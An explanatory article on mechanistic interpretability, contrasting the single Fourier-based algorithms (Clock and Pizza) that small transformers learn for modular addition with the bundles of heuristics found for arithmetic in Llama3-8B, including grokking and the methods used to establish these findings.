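# Single algorithms in small networks and bundles of heuristics in language models

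## What does it mean for a network to run one algorithm or many heuristics?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network's weights perform. In small networks that do a single mathematical task, researchers have recovered whole procedures, short enough to write on half a page. But in language models, which learn arithmetic only as a by-product of predicting text, they have more often found many partial mechanisms that each shift the answer slightly.

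Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network turns each number into an angle, combines the two angles and computes the answer from the total, using the same steps for all 12,769 possible pairs. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Meta's language model Llama3-8B completes "226 - 68 =". They found internal units that each respond to some feature of the problem, rather than a subtraction procedure. One unit is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and others are active when the first number is even. Some of these units directly raise the scores of answers that fit, others pass partial information to later layers, and together they give 158 the highest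 score. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, later found that Llama-3 models use a core of the same units when a sum is written as a word problem or as Python code.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to check a model's reasoning by examining its internals. A person who understands the few steps of an algorithm can predict its output on inputs nobody has tried, but understanding some of the heuristics in a bundle doesn't explain the rest. Even a sound mechanism may not determine the model's output, because cruder mechanisms running alongside it can outweigh it, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out.

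### The parts of a transformer

Both networks are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in Llama3-8B, any whole number up to 1,000, so "226 - 68 =" is four tokens. An embedding matrix replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and that vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position.

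*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of what happens next. The residual stream at a position is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so a layer can delete information only by adding its negative.

The network alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers consist of heads, which move information between positions. At the "=" sign, a head computes a query vector, and it computes a key vector at every position up to that point. It weights each position by how well the key matches the query, then adds the weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at "=". In Llama3-8B, only a few heads matter much for arithmetic, and each copies an operand or the operator to the final position.

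The other kind of layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons (thousands of them per layer in a model like Llama3-8B), and its output is a plain sum over them:

MLP(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … , where aᵢ(x) = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream, kᵢ is a fixed vector that determines which inputs activate neuron i, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The activation aᵢ(x) is a single number, the only part that changes with the input. The vector vᵢ is what the neuron writes to the stream, and training fixes it once and for all. (Some models compute aᵢ by a slightly longer formula; the sum stays the same.)

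After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and scales them into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each neuron's direct contribution to a token's logit is its activation times the dot product of the vector it writes to the stream and the token's unembedding vector, leaving aside a final normalisation step (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*).

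Small contributions to a logit can together decide the answer because softmax exponentiates the logits. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logit of 158 and nothing to that of 157. One neuron alone multiplies the odds of 158 over 157 by about 1.6, and all ten together multiply them by about 148.

Every transformer adds up contributions to its logits, including the one that does addition modulo 113, so this summing doesn't show that a model uses a bag of heuristics. A single algorithm and a bag of heuristics can differ only in what the contributions are and how they depend on one another, and it takes experiments to find that out.

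### Ablation, patching and probing

The crudest experiment is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is easy to do but hard to interpret, since zero has no special meaning for most components. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 2.8 and 3.2 on every prompt in a task. Setting it to 0 gives later layers inputs that never occur in normal use, and the resulting damage may have little to do with losing the small variation that carried the information. Mean ablation instead replaces the activation with its average over a set of prompts, about 3 in this example. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, this removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what is constant. The result therefore depends on the set of prompts. Averaging over only subtraction problems preserves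 the information that the task is subtraction, but averaging over all four operations may remove it.

Ahmad and colleagues place these interventions on a single scale. For a pair of matching true and false statements, +1 is a component's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the other statement, and 0 is the midpoint. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale depend on the data and vary from prompt to prompt, so two ablations of the same neuron can have quite different strengths.

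Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the activation carried information about which landmark it was. The experiment can detect only information that differs between the two prompts, so patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence can show where the model handles language but not where it handles the landmark.

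Patching can be done in two directions. Denoising copies an activation from a clean run, where the model answers correctly, into a run on a corrupted prompt, and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, and tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the output, but noising only one has no effect, so an experimenter who only used noising would conclude that neither mattered. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same distinction mathematically for patching and ablation when several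 parts are redundant.

An algorithm with serial steps resembles the first toy circuit, and a bag of heuristics loosely resembles the second. The second resemblance is only loose because no single heuristic is enough, and each removal slightly reduces the correct answer's lead. We would expect many small effects, which are easy to miss and hard to add up. They are hard to add up because the noising score of one component also includes its interactions with the rest of the model, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They scored every attention head in GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019, in both directions on a task of completing a sentence with the right name. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was as low as 0.15.

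A linear probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, without intervening on the model. For a yes-or-no property, it computes w · x + b, where x is the activation vector and w and b are learned, and predicts yes if the result is positive. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the answer to an arithmetic prompt out of 1,000 candidates, using one probe for each layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the final position and only from layer 16 of Llama3-8B onward, and this helped the researchers locate the neurons that produce the answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but testing whether later layers use it requires patching or ablation.

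This work usually produces a circuit, a subset of the model's components said to carry out a given behaviour. Some definitions require the subset to be minimal, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically test only whether it is sufficient. The standard check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, a score called faithfulness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, has stricter criteria for strong evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The replacement is the most demanding criterion, because researchers can correctly identify the components in a circuit without knowing whether they run an algorithm.

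### Four properties that separate an algorithm from a heuristic

There is no agreed test for whether a network runs one algorithm or many heuristics. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe the field as searching for a "succinct algorithmic process" behind a model's decisions while lacking a precise notion of a valid one. Here, an algorithm is one procedure whose steps depend on each other and which gives the right answer for every input in its domain. A heuristic is a simple rule that applies to some inputs and raises the scores of some answers, but doesn't determine the answer by itself. These definitions combine four properties that are useful to consider separately.

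**Coverage of the domain.** An algorithm gives the right answer on every input in its domain. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) formally defines a heuristic as a rule that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. For example, choosing the quantity with the larger number is right for 5 cm against 3 cm but wrong for 110 cm against 1.2 m. The network unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 has much narrower coverage. It doesn't apply to most subtractions, and where it does, it only narrows the answer to about thirty candidates.

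Later steps in an algorithm depend on earlier ones, so ablating an early step should make the later ones fail. In column addition, the carry from the units column is added to the tens column, so a mistake in the units can make the tens wrong too. If a network uses many independent heuristics instead, its performance should decline gradually as an experimenter removes them.

A **shared intermediate result** is a quantity that the network computes once and then uses whatever the input. In the modular addition network, it is the combined angle. After computing it, the network treats 55 + 71 and 100 + 26 as the same problem. Sasaki and colleagues looked for a counterpart in length comparisons, where an algorithm would convert both lengths to one unit and then compare them. They fitted regressions to how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model from 2025, preferred one answer over the other. For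 metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, a regression on the two converted lengths explained 3.5% of the variance, while a regression on which number is larger and which unit is larger explained 76%.

One way to distinguish a single algorithm from a bag of heuristics is by how long a description each needs. The modular addition procedure takes a few lines to describe, however many pairs of numbers there are. A bag of heuristics needs a line for every rule, and Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 neurons in each of 16 layers for each arithmetic operation. But the length depends on the basis, the set of directions used to describe activations or weights. A neuron-by-neuron description of the modular addition network is a long list of periodic activation patterns, and it becomes short only when it uses sines and cosines.

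A procedure can have some of these properties without the others. A lookup table of all 12,769 sums has complete coverage but none of the other three properties. The rule "the larger number wins" is very short but lacks coverage. The modular addition network is a mixed case, since it runs its calculation at five frequencies in parallel and adds up the results. The steps at each frequency depend on each other but not on the steps at other frequencies. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a small-scale version of the parallel mechanisms in language models.

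The bag of heuristics is less clear-cut too. Some of its units depend on earlier ones, and a unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs some estimate of the result. If hundreds of such units use the same internal estimate, the bag has a shared intermediate result, and a better basis might shorten its long list of rules. If each unit works out its range separately from the operands, there is no such shared result. Heuristics and exact computation may also coexist in one model, as Sasaki and colleagues stress about their own result.

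## How does a small network add numbers modulo 113?

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 113. It has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and at the "=" position it produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

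The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, each a single update of the weights based on all the training pairs. They also used weight decay with a strength of 1, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7. The trained network's loss on the test pairs was 2.4×10⁻⁷, so it can't simply be looking up memorised sums.

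### Adding angles instead of numbers

The algorithm starts in the embedding matrix, which stores a separate vector for each number from 0 to 112 and so can hold any function of the number. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding of a number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle wa. Increasing a by 1 moves the point by k/113 of a turn. This pair is called a Fourier feature and has period 113/k.

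The attention and MLP layers then combine the points for a and b into a single point at the sum of their angles, using the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

This is the hard step, because the network has to multiply two quantities that both vary with the input, and most of its operations only add. The network doesn't need a separate step to reduce the sum modulo 113. Adding 113 to a number turns its point through k full circles, so a sum and its remainder share the same point.

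Every candidate answer c then gets a score, which depends on the angle between the combined point and the point for c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store, so this step is only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer and at no other c. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, state this as an identity that holds for every frequency from 1 to 112. The network nevertheless runs the calculation at several frequencies and adds up the scores, each with its own weight αₖ:

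logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ·cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

Nanda and colleagues call this procedure Fourier multiplication. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls it the Clock algorithm, because hours on a clock face add in the same way. For example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

A modulus of 7 makes it easy to do by hand. Let a = 3 and b = 6, so that the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, which puts 3 at 154.3° and 6 at 308.6°. Their coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434) and (0.623, −0.782). The two identities give (−0.22, 0.97) for the combined point, which is at 102.9°, or two sevenths of a turn. Scoring all seven candidates at frequencies 1 and 2 gives:

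| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. At frequency 2, the wrong answers that score highest are 5 and 6, which are not those neighbours, so no wrong answer scores well at both frequencies. Adding frequency 2 therefore raises the lead to 1.60, whereas doubling the weight on frequency 1 would have raised it only to 0.75.

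With 113 candidates the problem is much worse. At any single frequency, two wrong answers lie just 1/113 of a turn from the right one and score 0.998. At frequency 14 these are the answers off by 8, since 8 × 14 = 112, one less than 113. At frequency 35 the same answers score −0.99, which eliminates them. The trained network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, would score about 2.6.

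To get its loss as low as it does, the network has to make the correct answer's logit roughly 15 higher than any other. A single cosine would need a weight of nearly 10,000 to produce that gap, while five cosines would need weights of about 6 each. Weight decay penalizes very large weights, so it's unsurprising that the network uses several cosines.

The particular frequencies are arbitrary. Four other runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, ended up with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this, in a simpler two-layer network, to competition inside each neuron. Every neuron starts with all the frequencies, and the one with the largest initial size and the best alignment between input and output weights outgrows the rest.

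### The evidence from weights and ablations

The first clue was periodicity. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix, rewriting it in terms of sine and cosine waves instead of individual numbers. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies were appreciable. Later layers use five of them, the key frequencies listed above. In the project's first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum say they don't know why the embedding has the sixth. The attention patterns, neuron activations and logits were also periodic. A network could contain periodic features without using them to add, so this evidence is only suggestive.

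The weights that connect the neurons to the logits provide better evidence. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron-logit map, which has 113 rows and 512 columns. If the scoring formula is right, the map should contain only ten directions, cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each of the five key frequencies. A matrix built from only those directions matched the map with a residual under 0.55% of the map's norm.

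Each direction also corresponds to a weighted sum of neurons, and that sum should equal cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). For the cosine at frequency 14, the measured sum was 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb), plus small terms. The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across the ten directions, the predicted function explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

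The network produces about 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of a, b and c. The formula with five fitted weights explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's reduced the test loss from 2.4×10⁻⁷ to 4.7×10⁻⁸, so the 5% that the formula missed was slightly harmful on balance.

Individual neurons also follow a simple pattern, though less closely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency, including their products, explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. These neurons also affect the logits almost entirely at their own frequency. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14, for example, contribute almost nothing at the other four. Nanda and Lieberum aren't sure what another group of neurons is for. Those neurons are active on every input, so ReLU never changes their values.

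The same algorithm can use different numbers of neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with different learning rules and found the same periodic computation in circuits that ranged from a small group of neurons to nearly all of them. A mechanism spread over many neurons may therefore still be a single algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by ablation and replacement:

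| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4×10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted expressions | 2.5×10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neuron activations | 5.5×10⁻⁸ |
| Remove every part of the logits except the key frequencies | 7.2×10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2×10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

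The loss in the last row is worse than uniform guessing would give. In every other row the network answers essentially every pair correctly, so the losses differ only because the network is more or less confident. Removing any single key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. In the four other runs, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2×10⁻⁷ to about 6×10⁻⁸.

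This is very strong evidence by the standards of the field. The researchers predicted which parts the network didn't need, and when they removed more than 99% of the Fourier components of the logits, its performance improved slightly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) later reported a similar computation in a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime, where logarithms turn the product into a sum. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add pictures of numbers.

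### Where the multiplication happens

The evidence is thinner for the hard step, the products of sines and cosines. Part of the answer lies in the attention layer. At the "=" position, each head divides its attention between a and b, and Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to a is close to

½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

for some frequency, with constants α and β that differ between heads. This explains about 98% to 99% of the variance. To see how a product arises, suppose that β is zero and that the head copies cos(wa) from the first position and cos(wb) from the second. Its output is then

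½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

and expanding the square gives a term in cos(wa)·cos(wb).

But only two of the four heads work like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and carry nearly the same content, so their patterns cancel out and together they only amplify all five key frequencies. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come from the neurons.

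ReLU can produce them, because bending a sum of two waves creates a product term. Nanda and Lieberum give an example:

ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695·cos x + 0.695·cos y + 0.43·cos x·cos y

The network needs the last term, and the others have to cancel when it adds up many neurons. The paper doesn't derive how they cancel in this network. Nanda and Lieberum call the details "highly convoluted". In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out that the original analysis describes the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other. The researchers could establish whether this network's output is correct by checking all 12,769 pairs, but that wouldn't be possible for a network with too many inputs to list.

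Later work on simpler networks shows how the cancellation can work. He and colleagues trained a two-layer network without attention to add modulo 23. Each of its neurons has one frequency and a phase φ, a shift in where its wave starts, and receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ). The neuron's output weight for candidate c follows cos(wc+2φ), with exactly twice the phase. If the neuron squares its input, its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

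cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2cos(wc+2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c)+4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the Clock's score. The other two badly distort the score from any single neuron, but they depend on φ, so they average out to zero over a group of neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle.

The network's neurons use ReLU rather than squaring, but He et al. found that the difference hardly matters. When they replaced ReLU with x² or the absolute value after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, it fell to about 4%, close to chance. The computation depends on the even part of the activation function, which gives the same output for x and −x.

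This derivation doesn't transfer directly to the network that adds modulo 113. The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) makes the scores depend on a−b, which they don't in the Clock formula. A similar factor is characteristic of a related procedure that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm. Yip and colleagues explain the averaging over phases in such networks as numerical integration. No equally clean account exists yet for the original network, which gets some products from attention and others from ReLU. In a later review of the project, Nanda considers the network successfully reverse-engineered but says that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

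### Grokking and its three phases

The network answered all its training pairs correctly early on, but it did badly on unseen pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers at OpenAI first described this delayed jump, known as grokking, in 2022. Judging by accuracy alone, the network appears to make no progress for thousands of epochs and then suddenly find the solution.

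Once they knew the finished mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could track how it developed during training. They computed two progress measures on saved copies of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms at the key frequencies. It falls as the algorithm begins to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. A memorised solution should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the key ones should barely affect it. Excluded loss therefore rises only when the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

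The measures divide training into three phases. During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss both fall while restricted loss stays high. The network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies.

From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss are both flat, but excluded loss climbs and restricted loss starts to fall. During this phase, which Nanda and colleagues call circuit formation, the network gradually replaces memorised answers with the rotation algorithm, and its weights shrink. The algorithm doesn't yet help on unseen pairs because the remaining memorisation still adds large errors there.

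The last phase, cleanup, runs from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay removes the remnants of memorisation, and both the total size of the weights and the test loss drop sharply. The network has therefore already built the mechanism by the time its performance on the test data suddenly improves.

A different kind of experiment supports that order of events. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied simpler networks that had fitted noisy training labels and got only 0.40% of answers right. It extracted the phases of the waves in their weights and used those phases to build idealised networks, which got 95.8% right. The original networks had already learned the relation between the phases, but everything else they had learned obscured it.

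The usual explanation for why training abandons a solution that already fits its data is that, with enough training pairs, the rotation algorithm needs less weight than memorising. Memorising takes more weight for every extra pair, while the algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs there are, so weight decay pushes the network towards the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' other runs fit this well. Networks that trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs never generalised within 40,000 epochs. Those with 30% to 50% grokked, and those with 60% or more generalised immediately. Without weight decay, the same network never formed the algorithm. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the delay before generalisation in 384 configurations of a network without attention and found that the amount of data mattered most. Doubling the data brought generalisation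 about four times sooner, compared with 1.2 times for doubling the width.

The efficiency explanation has also made correct predictions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the explanation predicted "ungrokking" before anyone had observed it. In ungrokking, a network that has grokked loses its ability to generalise when it continues training on a small enough dataset.

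Still, weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because the two-layer networks in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) grokked without it, as *To Grok Grokking* (2026) notes. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that the same can happen in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their classifier's inputs contain one faint feature that always reveals the right label and hundreds of random features. The weights on the random features quickly fit the training labels by coincidence, while the weight on the faint feature grows slowly, so accuracy on new examples lags behind. In this model, too much weight decay can prevent good accuracy. Generalisation without weight decay may not last, though. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that it broke down after about ten million steps of training on the same data.

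None of this explains why training arrives at sines and cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find a Fourier solution just because the network can represent one.

The boundaries between the phases are also less firm than the epoch numbers make them look. When test loss first dropped, the weights in He and colleagues' network were still growing, while those in the original network had been shrinking for thousands of epochs. *ExPLAIND* (2025) proposes different phases after memorisation, in which the network first builds its internal representations and then aligns its embedding with its output layer.

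The researchers could use the two progress measures to reconstruct how the mechanism formed, but not to predict that it would form, because both measures require the key frequencies, which they knew only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to predict when the jump will happen. Nanda and Lieberum add that excluded loss isn't strictly a measure of the training data, since they fitted the terms it removes to the logits for all pairs, including the test pairs. The measures are also specific to this algorithm, so applying the same approach to another task requires working out that task's mechanism first.

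## Do small networks always learn the same mechanism?

Nanda and colleagues based their account on one architecture and a few training runs. To test how widely it applies, Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the original network. In the other, they fixed the attention so that the "=" position always weighted both numbers equally. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. But fixed attention can't multiply anything, and the second network's logits didn't follow the Clock formula.

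### The Pizza algorithm

The network with fixed attention used the Pizza algorithm instead. It averages the points for a and b, which gives a midpoint inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

Pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The region around each line is a pair of opposite pizza slices, and the network has to work out which pair of slices contains the midpoint. The difficulty is that the line's angle is only half of w(a+b), and that the midpoint can lie on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which doubles the angle and is the same on both sides. ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The final scores differ from the Clock's by one factor:

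Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

In the earlier example of 3 + 6 modulo 7, the two points are nearly opposite each other at frequency 1, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the right answer scores only 0.22 instead of 1. At frequency 2 it scores 0.90. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the right answer still scores highest, but its lead is 0.76, compared with 1.60 for the Clock.

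Two measurements help tell the Clock and the Pizza apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses match, whereas in the Clock they generally don't. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a−b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts.

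| | Ordinary attention (Clock) | Fixed attention (Pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation needed | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Zhong and colleagues also kept only one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network's embedding. The Pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the logits, while the Clock formula explained 75%. With a single circle, the network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b.

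The full network partly makes up for this weakness with three fainter circles at twice the main frequencies. Doubling the frequency brings nearly opposite points close together. Each faint circle adds −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) to the scores, which helps the right answer most where the Pizza's own factor is near zero. Zhong and colleagues thought these circles did little for the final predictions, but Yip and colleagues found they make the logits more like the Clock's. This is a problem for distance irrelevance, which depends only on logits and so may not distinguish a network that runs the Pizza algorithm from one that runs the Clock.

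Using more frequencies doesn't remove the dependence on a−b. He and colleagues prove this for an idealised network that has every frequency and whose neurons square their inputs. Its logits have a peak at a+b and two false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer is 11 and the false peaks are at 6 and 16. The false peaks are harmless once the logits are large enough.

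### How architecture shifts the mechanism

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between the two architectures by blending learned attention with constant attention. They called the learned share the attention rate. The networks mostly learned the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high rates, with a sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks. The researchers think this is because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention, whose weights remain single numbers. They also suggest that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, using the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

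These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Such networks made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, but the rest also solved the task. Some of the others had embeddings shaped like lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these for later. The test for a clean circle is strict. Each of the embedding's four main directions has to follow a wave of a single frequency, so an embedding with ordinary circles would fail if those directions mixed two frequencies.

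### Are the Clock and the Pizza really different?

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that both architectures learn the same thing. The input to each MLP neuron, before ReLU, is close to cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ′). If the two phases are equal, the neurons at one frequency together carry two independent quantities, the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, whereas if the phases vary independently, they carry four, the coordinates of both points. Neither case produces the Clock's combined point on the circle.

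In hundreds of trained networks, the phases were nearly equal whether attention was fixed or learned. The researchers also examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. In one of its frequency groups, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc like the Pizza's. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

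That conclusion is too strong. In their appendix, gradient symmetricity still differs considerably between networks with fixed and learned attention, and some neurons in the networks with learned attention already receive products of the two inputs. Their training recipe also differed greatly from the original, using 90% of the pairs for training and far weaker weight decay. In the network that adds modulo 113, attention computes products at two of the five frequencies, though the new account fits the other three better.

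Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers examined different points in the network. Nanda and colleagues found the combined angle in the neurons' activations after ReLU, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for it before ReLU. A network can have the Pizza's midpoint going into the neurons and something close to the Clock's scores coming out.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

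One way to reconcile the accounts is to describe the networks more abstractly. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If a sum in this range leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the sum is the only number in both cosets.

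A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to divide by, so the researchers loosened the definition. For a frequency f that shares no factor with the modulus n, they define a step size d such that f·d leaves 1 after division by n. Adding d to a number moves it to the next position on the circle for that frequency. An approximate coset is a run of neighbours on that circle:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

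For example, 55 + 71 gives 13 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the step size is equivalent to −8, so 13 and its two nearest neighbours on each side are 110, 5, 13, 21 and 29. At frequency 35, the step size is 42, giving 42, 84, 13, 55 and 97. Only 13 is in both sets. A real neuron responds to a much wider run of numbers, because a cosine is positive over half its circle, and its response fades with distance instead of stopping at a boundary. The network therefore needs more than two frequencies and must add graded scores.

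McCracken and colleagues prove that a few random frequencies are enough. Let m be their number, and let each contribute a cosine with weight 1. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. This agrees well with the three to five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' networks. A modulus ten times larger needs only about two more frequencies.

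The experiments covered MLPs and transformers with up to four layers. In most settings, replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves did not reduce accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, across moduli of very different sizes. At modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embedding don't fit the logarithmic pattern. They learn all the available frequencies, about n/2. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

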